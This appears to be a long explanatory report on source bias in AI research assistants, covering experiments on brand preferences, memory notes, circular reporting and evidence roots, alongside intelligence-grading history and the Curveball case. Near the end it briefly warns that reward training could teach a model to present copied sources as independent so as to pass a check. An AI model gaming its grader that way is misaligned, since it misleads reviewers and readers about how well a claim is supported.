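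A model may often pick Walmart because the products there are better. Song and colleagues therefore compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites. A separate language model, which was not given the websites' names, judged whether each item met the requirements. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. To cancel out the effect of position, the researchers showed each list of results in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each place.

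All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most common websites in each domain, the median advantage of a preferred website was 15 percentage points and the median penalty for an avoided one was 18 points. Preferences were largely similar across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Asking a second model is therefore a weak check on this bias, since it probably prefers the same websites.

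The preference was strong enough that models chose worse items over better ones. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, counting only cases where a model selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, a typical model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. The figure was 2 percent when the websites were swapped and 19 percent when both were neutral.

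Two controlled tests isolated the effect of the name. In the first, Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and website names in the search results and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred websites and lowered those of avoided ones, each by about 6 points, and most of the change came from the address alone. In the second test, they swapped the names and addresses of two items and left the text as it was. An item did better under a preferred name for every model in every domain. The gain was 19 to 65 points for products, 3 to 24 for places to stay (where three results were not statistically significant) and 9 to 21 for scholarly works, the domain most relevant to research assistants.

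Song and colleagues then showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B) to choose the better of two products. Each product carried the name of an invented retailer, and the researchers varied how often one retailer had the better product. After training, they tested the models on pairs in which both products met the request equally well. They repeated the experiment with Amazon, which all three models already favored slightly over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

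| How often the retailer had the better product in training | Chosen from equal pairs: invented retailer | Chosen from equal pairs: Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The models learned to use a retailer's name as a shortcut because it usually appeared with the right answer, even though nobody rewarded them for choosing a retailer. Balanced training data removed most of their existing preference for Amazon, which had been 54 to 63 percent.

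Two other interventions reduced the bias without retraining. When a search result gave no price, models often justified their choice by assuming that the favored shop would be cheap. Song and colleagues tested five models on pairs of products without prices, and the models chose the preferred shop's product 69 to 96 percent of the time. Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered this rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, to between 59 and 94 percent. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to price had almost no effect, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the rate by 7 to 23 points.

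That last instruction only replaces one assumption with another, and whoever writes it has to know which shop the model undervalues. Supplying the missing information is a better remedy for a research assistant. Assistants often answer from snippets, so opening the full page before choosing a source would give them more facts and make them rely less on the publisher's name.

### What the assistant remembers about the user

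In early 2025, before these experiments, Proma, Pate and colleagues studied which news outlets models favor. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, they prompted GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to support or refute political claims with headlines from ten outlets. The models tended to name left-leaning outlets, but the headlines in nearly all of the complete citations matched no real article. The study is now mostly of historical interest because current assistants choose among real documents.

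In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested whether notes about a user affect which sources an AI assistant chooses. Many assistants keep short notes of this kind and add them to later conversations. In early October 2026, Hagar gave six models five questions about the American midterm elections, each with the same ten search results, and varied only the note. The results included equal numbers of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, plus one containing a false or conspiratorial claim. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered every question ten times with each note, for 3,000 trials in all.

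The only information in one kind of note was that the user liked to read a certain publisher. The model received no instruction to act on it, yet the publisher appeared among the first three citations more often, by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and 39 points for right-leaning ones. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

The increase took different forms in the two companies' models because they cite different numbers of sources. Without a note, the Claude models cited around seven of the ten articles, usually including the favored publisher's, so the note mainly moved that publisher up the list. Its chance of appearing anywhere in the answer rose by at most 16 percentage points, but its chance of being cited first rose by 10 to 54 points. The GPT models cited only about three articles, so the note often brought in a publisher they would otherwise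 have left out. A right-leaning publisher appeared among the first three citations in 8 percent of GPT-6 Luna's answers without the note and 58 percent with it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the figure rose from 24 to 78 percent. A decision maker who reads the whole source list would see much the same evidence from Claude with or without the note, but often different evidence from the GPT models.

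Other notes had smaller effects. Without any note, all six models leaned left in their first three citations. A note that the user was a Republican moved the balance to the right by about one source in every five answers. A note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity had a similar effect. This second note also led Claude Opus 5.5 to cite the misleading article in 54 percent of its answers, up from 24 percent, although citing an article does not mean endorsing it. The OpenAI models never cited the misleading articles.

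Hagar held the search results constant, so the experiment does not show whether notes also change the searches. If the purchasing manager once told an assistant that she likes a certain trade magazine, the assistant might put that magazine first in its answer on the dressing, and a colleague who received the report would have no way of knowing why.

### Curated collections and the open web

An organization can avoid some of these problems by limiting its assistant to approved documents. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open web search before Iceland's referendum of August 29, 2026, on resuming talks to join the European Union. A system built on Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 expert-written articles from a University of Iceland website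 and once by searching the open web. From May to early July, five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

The web version was judged to answer the question 92 percent of the time and the curated version 49 percent. The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they contained little about the current debate. When the curated version failed to answer, it usually reported that its material was insufficient, as an assistant should.

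The web version reached more material but used weaker sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35 percent of its answers, most often as untrustworthy. They frequently complained that a page was partisan or an opinion piece. They flagged a source in 6 percent of the curated version's answers, but the rates are not comparable because reviewers could flag curated articles only for being out of date. A fairer comparison is that, among answers that addressed the question, reviewers found the sources relevant in 78 percent of the curated answers and 65 percent of the web answers.

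Web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to address the question, stay on topic and read well in Icelandic, so checking answers for these qualities would not have caught the weak sources.

The web version's instructions already included a list of trusted websites. To measure its effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions on Gemini 3 Pro with and without the list. The listed websites received 21 percent of the citations with it and 12 percent without it. Small technical details may matter as much. The system under review never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The test of the list used nearly the same setup a few days apart but asked for citations in a different format, and RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it.

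Searching the curated collection first and then the web would give some of the benefits of both, as long as the answer shows where each source came from. But choosing which documents to approve can also introduce bias. If the hospital's library contained only the four favorable trials, an assistant restricted to it would repeat the original error, and its answer would seem more authoritative.

### When a preference is sound

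Researchers are often right to prefer reputable sources, so the preferences found in these experiments are not necessarily mistakes. A publisher's name can indicate things that a search result does not show, such as whether an editor checked the figures. Song and colleagues found that the models tended to prefer websites whose items met users' requirements well, so the preferences partly reflected real quality. Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been reasonable guesses, because the judge saw only the title and a snippet and could miss that an item met a requirement.

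An assistant's preference for a source is a sound prior if the source's record on similar questions predicts something the assistant cannot yet see, and if the assistant drops the preference once it can see that information directly. For example, a shop's history of low prices is relevant when a product's price is missing, but it should not affect any judgement about price once both products' prices are visible and equal. The invented retailers are a clear case of bias. A retailer's name was a useful clue in training, where it went with the better product 80 percent of the time, but it should not have affected the choice between two products that visibly met the same request. The user's taste in publishers is not a sound prior for a factual question either, since liking a magazine does not make it more accurate.

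Even a sound prior causes bias if the assistant uses it to decide which documents to read. In the dressing case, each unfavorable trial had a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The manager might trust the six missing trials less than the four in well-known journals, and so move their ratio closer to 1, the value for worthless evidence.

| Likelihood ratio given to each of the six missing trials | Odds that the dressing works | Probability |
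|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (full trust) | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 1/3 | about 1 to 3 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 (ignored) | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

Leaving the trials out has the same effect as declaring them worthless. A manager who saw the trials but doubted them would end up far less confident than one who never saw them. If well-known journals are more likely to publish favorable trials, the quality of those journals does not correct the error.

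An assistant that has to filter its results could still open a few of the rejected documents at random and compare their findings with those of the ones it kept. If the rejected trials are mostly unfavorable and the kept ones mostly favorable, the assistant should read more of the rejected ones before it answers.

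## Rating the source and rating the claim

An assistant that favors a document because of its publisher merges its judgement of how good the source is with its judgement of how likely a particular claim is to be true. Intelligence services have tried to keep these judgements separate since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's intelligence division developed a two-part code for grading reports. The code, which NATO members still use, has a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility.

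| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true, and the number on how well the claim fits everything else the agency knows. A new source gets an F, and a claim that nobody can compare with anything gets a 6, so these grades mean that there is too little information to judge, not that the source or claim is the worst kind.

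Suppose a dock worker tells an intelligence officer that a freighter unloaded missile parts on Tuesday night. The officer first rates the worker. Of the ten earlier reports that could be checked, eight were true, so the worker gets a B. The officer then rates the claim without considering who made it. Port schedules show a freighter at that berth on Tuesday, and the country has bought missile parts by sea before, but no other source mentions this cargo. The claim is plausible and unconfirmed, so it gets a 3, and the report is rated B3. An officer who raised the 3 to a 2 because the worker is usually right would break the rules, since the letter already accounts for the worker's record.

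### How officers use the code

In practice, the two ratings tend to match. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a U.S. Army field exercise in which 87 percent of the rated reports had matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 percent. Some matching is natural, because good sources send more true reports, but when three in four reports get the same grade, the ratings do little to distinguish them. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the official answer on the number about half the time, and on the letter much less often. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their ratings.

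In his own experiment, Samet gave 37 Army captains a series of tasks near the end of their intelligence training and repeated the main ones two weeks later. One task was to guess a report's missing number from its letter, or the reverse. Only ten captains treated the two as unrelated, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good number, and 24 of the 37 said they could not really judge the two separately. Samet thought this was reasonable. If an officer knows nothing else about a claim, the best estimate of its truth is how often the source is right.

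The captains also disagreed about what the labels meant. When asked how probable a report was if its source was "fairly reliable", they gave answers from 40 to 80 percent, and their answers for "possibly true" covered the same range. They largely agreed, however, on which combinations were better, and any two captains' rankings had a correlation of 0.89 on average. A reader can therefore tell roughly how a B3 report ranks against other reports, but not how probable it is.

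The captains' average estimates of the probability that a report was true were:

| Credibility of the claim | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

A one-step drop in credibility lowered the estimate about as much as a two-step drop in reliability. When the captains had to choose between a report with a better reliability rating and one with a better credibility rating, they chose the latter 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

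The number scale is also inconsistent because its top label, "confirmed by other sources," gives a reason for believing a claim, while the next four give degrees of belief. Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources confirm one another's report of something highly improbable.

In 2023, David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues reported that analysts who judged the same grades twice were more consistent when the two ratings matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 and E1. Their samples were small, but later experiments with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 non-experts found the same pattern. This is a problem for the code, because conflicting grades are the ones for which two scales carry more information than one. Mandel and colleagues did not find that the number outweighed the letter, so this part of Samet's result may depend on the task.

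### Replacing the labels with numbers

Samet proposed replacing both ratings with one figure, the probability that the report is true, based on everything the rater knows. Agencies would still keep each source's record, perhaps separately for different subjects, to help them decide whom to ask. NATO intelligence staff had already argued in 1970 that numbers would work better across languages and in computers. Numbers can also be tested, because about 70 percent of the reports rated at 70 percent should turn out to be true. Samet expected raters to find this test very hard to pass, and recommended training them with feedback on their results.

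Merging the two ratings into a single figure can lead analysts to count evidence twice. If the port schedule raised the officer's estimate, an analyst who has both the estimate and the schedule may count the schedule again. Analysts could instead record the two judgements separately and combine them with Bayes' rule. The number becomes the odds that the claim is true before the analyst hears from this source, and the letter becomes the likelihood ratio of the source's report.

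For example, suppose a source gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the claim was as likely as not beforehand, the report raises its probability to 90 percent. If the claim started at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the report raises it to 50 percent, or even odds. The officer can pass on just the likelihood ratio, and the next analyst can apply it to different starting odds without counting the port schedule twice.

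### Access and motive

A source's record does not show whether the source could have known a particular fact. In 2001, an Iraqi general with a perfect record could have honestly told the CIA that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he did not yet know that Saddam Hussein had given them up. He would have said the same whether or not the weapons existed, so his report would have had a likelihood ratio of 1, even coming from a source rated A for reliability.

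The dock worker saw crates come off the freighter, but may not have known what was in them. The officer should therefore split the report in two. The worker is a good source for the unloading. The officer needs to know who told the worker about the contents, and may have to rate that person F.

Suppose there is an even chance that the worker had some way of knowing the contents and, when informed, is right 90 percent of the time. When uninformed, the worker is equally likely to mention missile parts or something else. The likelihood ratio is then

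(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3.

The ratio would have been 9 if the worker had been certain to know. Motive can reduce it further. If the officer pays only for news of weapons, and the worker therefore always mentions missile parts when uninformed, the ratio drops to 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7.

A source can have good access and a bad motive, or the reverse, which is a reason to record the two separately. The manufacturer of the wound dressing has complete access to its own trials and a strong interest in favorable results. A nurse who has used the dressing on one ward knows much less but has nothing to sell. If the manufacturer reported that a trial had failed, its motive would make the report more convincing. A source with a high reliability letter may still have a dishonest motive, since an adversary can earn the source that letter by letting it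 tell the truth.

### Models that notice a flaw and use the source anyway

Language models often fail to evaluate a source's evidence even when they are able to. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this in *Trust, but Don't Verify* with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. The models read workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same figure, which concerned customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. The models then gave their own estimates. One source sometimes backed its estimate with a sensible method and valid statistics, and sometimes with the same method but impossible statistics.

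In the retention case, the impossible statistic was a 95 percent confidence interval (the range that allows for sampling error) only 0.06 percentage points wide. With 2,400 customers and a 75 percent retention rate, it should have been about 3.5 points wide. When the models were given the claim alone and asked to review its statistics, they identified this flaw 95 to 100 percent of the time. In the advertising case, where spotting the flaw required specialist knowledge, they identified it in at most 23 percent of reviews. They also criticized every valid claim they were given, so a criticism meant little unless it named the specific flaw.

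The flaw made little difference when the flawed source was one of four. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate from 0, if it matched the other sources, to 1, if it matched the source under test. In one thread, the other sources put retention at about 82 percent, while an analyst put it at 49 percent with an impossibly narrow interval. Sonnet 4.5 flagged the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight. It produced an estimate of 52 to 55 percent, which scored almost 0.9.

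The next table gives the average scores when no other source agreed with the one being tested. The last two columns show the results when the models received a checklist of the exact statistical checks to perform.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
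| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. The more specific instructions also reduced trust in valid statistics, so Pradhan and Goley describe the effect as blanket skepticism. That description fits Opus and Sonnet, but the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost little of its trust in the valid ones. The checklist is still an unrealistic remedy, because its writer must know in advance which flaws to expect.

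A source that described its method in jargon from the wrong field had hardly more influence on the models than one that described no method. The models seem to respond to whether a source sounds like competent analysis, and then accept its numbers. In the two open models that Pradhan and Goley examined internally, a simple classifier could usually use the model's internal activity to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim appeared alone, but it did little better than chance when four sources were present.

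This suggests that an assistant should examine each source separately and record its verdict before reading the sources together. When a check is simple arithmetic, as with the width of a confidence interval, ordinary software can run it on every source without flagging valid figures.

### Newspaper names and authorship labels

Some models have in effect learned their own letter grades for news outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave vision-language models screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight newspapers and broadcasters. They asked whether each outlet was a credible news source and measured how strongly the models leaned toward "yes". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of "yes" ranged from about 550 to 1 in favor for the *New York Times* to about 100 to 1 against for the *National Enquirer*, although the size of these odds depends on how the question is worded.

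The order of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets. With so few outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The model also made mistakes, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the service's order. Among the seven models tested, the larger ones had stronger preferences and ranked outlets more like humans did.

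Liao and Cao then varied the articles too, giving some good sourcing and others warning signs. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the content did, and the model still rated an article full of warning signs as credible when it appeared under a respected outlet's name. An individual author's name and references to authorities in the text did not override the content in the same way. Some of the outlet's effect is appropriate, because the question asked about the source, and one bad article shouldn't destroy a newspaper's credibility. But a research assistant might use its rating of the source as its rating of the claim.

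On another test, labels affected models' ratings less than people's. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a slippery slope argument. They told different groups that a human, an AI or a combination of the two had written the comments, and told one group nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw no label gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40, while people who believed that a human had written them gave 3.35. The labels mainly raised ratings of the fallacious comments and made little difference to ratings of the sound ones.

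GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and no label reliably changed their scores. But all three separated sound comments from fallacious ones less clearly than people who saw no label did. Gemini separated them by 1.24 points and the other two models by about 0.7. People gave the sound comments 3.84 on average, so those who saw no label separated the two kinds by roughly 1.4 points.

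The two experiments are compatible. A model's training data includes a great deal about the *New York Times*, whereas the label "written by human" indicates little about quality. Nahar and colleagues also showed the models one comment at a time, the condition in which Pradhan and Goley's models identified flaws. The result from Nahar and colleagues supports using models to judge arguments one by one, but it does not show that a famous name won't influence a model when it combines several documents.

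### What to record, and what to show

Software can enforce the separation that the captains found hard. An assistant can ask a model to rate the claim with the publisher's name and address hidden, then to rate the source in a separate request that leaves out the claim's rating. The separation will be imperfect when the text reveals the publisher, but the model can't copy one rating from the other.

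For the manufacturer's page about one of its trials, the assistant's record might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Record on this subject | Ten earlier claims checked, eight accurate |
| Access | Ran the trial and holds the data |
| Gain from being believed | Sells the dressing |
| Odds of the claim without this source | Even |
| Check of the figures | Confidence interval fits the number of patients |

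The first item should give the counts, because eight accurate claims out of ten is weak evidence of reliability. A source whose long-run accuracy is anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent could produce that record. Most web pages will have no record, and the assistant should say so. It could use a model's opinion of the publisher as a provisional guess if it labels the opinion as a guess.

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024), which covers 175 papers, describes two ways to use credibility signals. A program can show readers the separate signals, like a nutrition label, or combine them into a score that affects which documents a search returns. The survey found no standard scale for these scores. It cites an experiment in which accurate indicators from an AI helped people recognize misinformation, even though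 other people's opinions also influenced them.

An assistant should use a source's rating as a weight when it combines the evidence, because a reader cannot easily adjust a written conclusion for the reliability of 20 sources. The weight should act as a likelihood ratio and never as a cutoff, since dropping a doubtful source treats it as worthless. The assistant should also show the reader the reasons for the rating, such as "sells the dressing", rather than a grade alone. A grade alone might affect people as the authorship labels did, and readers would interpret it differently, as the captains did with "fairly reliable".

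The weights will often be guesses. The assistant can test how much they matter by repeating the calculation with equal weights for all sources. If the conclusion changes, the assistant should report both results and name the source whose rating made the difference.

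## Telling corroboration from repetition

Even an assistant that weights each source correctly will be overconfident if it counts the same evidence several times. NATO's code gives its best credibility grade only to claims that other sources confirm, so its users have to know whether those sources are independent. American intelligence agencies got this wrong in 2002, when they relied almost entirely on one man's stories to conclude that Iraq had biological weapons.

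### Curveball

According to Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, a man code-named Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999, asked for asylum, and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which translated it from German into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent the other American agencies almost 100 reports from him.

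Nobody established whether Curveball had worked on such a program. The WMD Commission found that the DIA's human intelligence branch saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his reports detailed and technically plausible, but a well-informed liar could have produced such reports too. Germany refused to let the CIA question him. The one American who met him before the war noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile factories used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

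The agencies' confidence grew anyway. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2002 they said with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the information about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides the original source, there were three others, with one report each. The DIA had labeled one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts started using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war. Investigators in Iraq found no evidence of mobile factories.

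In December 2002, a CIA official listed other evidence that seemed to support Curveball. Technical intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed, and American contractors had built equipment to his design and found that it worked. But anyone who had visited the site could describe the buildings, and a workable design does not show that Iraq built it. As evidence of a weapons program, both findings had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The official also cited Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation" that UN inspectors had found. These came from a separate source but showed only that Iraq had considered the idea.

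Curveball also influenced judgements on subjects he had claimed no inside knowledge of. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes one analyst who told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on confidence about biological ones.

The Commission found similar faults in the president's daily briefs. Some attributed information to several sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one. Frequent reports on a topic also gave the impression of growing confirmation, even when they all came from the same source. Answers to one official's follow-up questions could lead to still more briefs.

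People inside the CIA made the same mistake. In autumn 2002, a German representative told the head of the CIA's European division, Tyler Drumheller, that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller first thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources. He later said he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director before Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003, but both denied it. Powell told the UN that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account.

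After the war, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. He had also claimed he was at a fatal accident in 1998, but he was not in Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. It suspected that he had lied to get asylum.

### How one report becomes many

Circular reporting occurs when one report arrives through several channels and people count it as several reports. Curveball lied, but circular reporting can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a French officer interviews a defector and shares the report with British and American colleagues, leaving out the defector's name to protect him. The British include the information in their own assessment, also without the name, and send it to Washington. An American analyst now has a French report and a British one that seem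 to confirm each other. If the analyst cites both in an assessment sent to Paris, the French may take it as confirmation of their original report.

Something close to this happened with Curveball. The CIA official's list of supporting evidence noted that several foreign services had also judged him credible, but they were judging the same man's account. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA called probable mobile weapons factories. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified parts similar to those he had described. The trailers seemed to confirm his story, but the CIA was using that story to help explain what they were. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

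The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger had a similar weakness. The CIA had three reports about it from a foreign service and in 2003 concluded that they were based on forged documents. The reports could therefore be false even if everyone except the forger was honest. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

News outlets run the same articles for ordinary commercial reasons. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that in a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9 percent had text that closely matched an article from another outlet. This is probably an underestimate, since the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and would have missed many matching articles.

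They then classified 150 of the matching pairs. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news agency story. Another 40 pairs came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 from syndication (licensed material such as columns) and eight from press releases. In one pair, one outlet had republished the other's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

### The arithmetic of repeated reports

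Suppose an article reports that a new wound dressing speeds healing. If such an article is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 3. Ten such articles with independent evidence would have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 99.998 percent.

Now suppose that nine of the articles are copies of the first, and that their editors would have copied it whether or not it was true. Once the first article exists, the copies are equally likely under both hypotheses, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 3 × 1⁹ = 3, which raises the probability only to 75 percent. If an editor calls the hospital before reprinting the story, the call may add evidence.

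A report's evidence root is the original observation, interview, measurement or dataset from which its support derives. If five articles derive from one trial and five from another, there are two roots and the combined ratio is 3² = 9, for a probability of 90 percent. Any other split between the two trials, such as nine articles and one, would give the same result.

The same reasoning applies to Curveball's reports. Suppose the first had a likelihood ratio of 3. If he would have kept elaborating on his story whether or not the mobile factories existed, the ratio is still 3 after the next 99. Later reports would raise it only if they gave investigators new details to check and those details held up. One such detail, the wall, did not hold up.

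Sources can also be partly dependent. Suppose an article is favorable 75 percent of the time if the claim is true and 25 percent of the time if it is false. A second article has a probability d of simply copying the first, and otherwise relies on its own evidence. If the first article is favorable, the likelihood ratio of a favorable second article is

(d + (1 − d) × 0.75) / (d + (1 − d) × 0.25).

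| Chance that the second article is a copy (d) | Likelihood ratio of the second article | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Even a modest chance of copying greatly reduces the value of a second article. An assistant that cannot tell whether two articles rely on the same original source can estimate d and use the corresponding ratio.

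### Language models and copied news

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. They made up claims about people who do not exist, such as where someone was born, so that the models could not already know the answer. They showed one or more news reports of each claim to Llama 3.2 (the 3-billion-parameter version), phi4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether the claim was true. All four models are smaller or older than the best current ones. In some tests, the researchers added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

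The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims about invented people. They accepted at most 1 percent of these claims when they saw no report.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Ten copies with note | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 51% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 57% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 20% | 100% |
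| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A model that counted evidence correctly would accept a claim as often from three labelled copies as from a single report, but none of the four models did. The note about three copies had little effect on Llama and phi4, while it led Gemini Pro to reject every claim, including true ones that it would often have accepted from a single report. Gemini Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim.

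Gemini Pro was more likely to accept a claim when copies of a report were worded differently than when they were identical, although rewording a report adds no evidence. The number of outlets affected the two smaller models. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent.

Since a note is unreliable, Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies. Their software used two tests to group reports that seemed to derive from one another, then showed the model only the earliest report in each group. The first test looked for matching text. It caught 92 percent of reprints with small edits, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. The second test treated the later of two articles as a copy if less than 40 percent of its names, dates, figures and quotations were missing from the earlier one. This caught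 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

In the most realistic trial, the researchers inserted claims into real news articles and ran both tests on them. Removing copies cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57 to 9 percent for reprints and from 67 to 14 percent for rewrites. The reprint result overstates how well this works, because the researchers had used the same text matching to find those reprints. When the rewriting model also invented details to make its articles look independent, removing copies cut the share from 67 to 34 percent.

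The drawback was that the models also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama. Repetition had made Llama more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

### Training a model to recognize evidence roots

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had all passed the company's own check for correctness. In 33 percent of them, the assistant cited several pages for its main claim, but the pages all derived from one original source.

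The researchers then trained reward models, which score another model's answers during training. These models apply up to six checks in order: whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two sources support it, whether those sources have at least two roots, whether the answer mentions any conflict, whether it reports the agreement or disagreement accurately, and whether it weighs conflicting sources sensibly. The score is the number of the first check the answer fails, or 7 if it fails none.

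On 1,160 test cases, a model with 4 billion parameters gave exactly the right score 83.9 percent of the time, up from 38.3 percent before training. A model 80 times larger, without this training, reached 86.6 percent. These figures cover all the checks. On the root check alone, the smaller model had an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues also used the small model to train another model to write better-supported answers from a fixed set of documents. Training raised the share of answers that passed the root check and all the checks before it from 31 to 62 percent. Much of the improvement came from citing more sources. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share with at least two roots rose only from 57 to 65 percent. The model could not search again, and some sets of documents contained only one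 root, so it could not have passed every time.

The test cases are mainly in Chinese and come from one service, so the results may not carry over to other languages or services. The method may also teach a model to present copies as independent, because it rewards the model for finding two roots. An assistant should therefore show which documents it assigned to each root, so that someone can check the count.

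### Tracing, grouping and counting

An assistant could apply the idea in five steps:

1. List the main claims in the draft answer and the documents that support each one.
2. For each document, find where its support for that claim came from. Follow links, agency credits and phrases such as "according to the company" until reaching an original observation or a dead end.
3. Group the documents by root.
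4. Count the roots. If there is only one, search for another before writing the answer.
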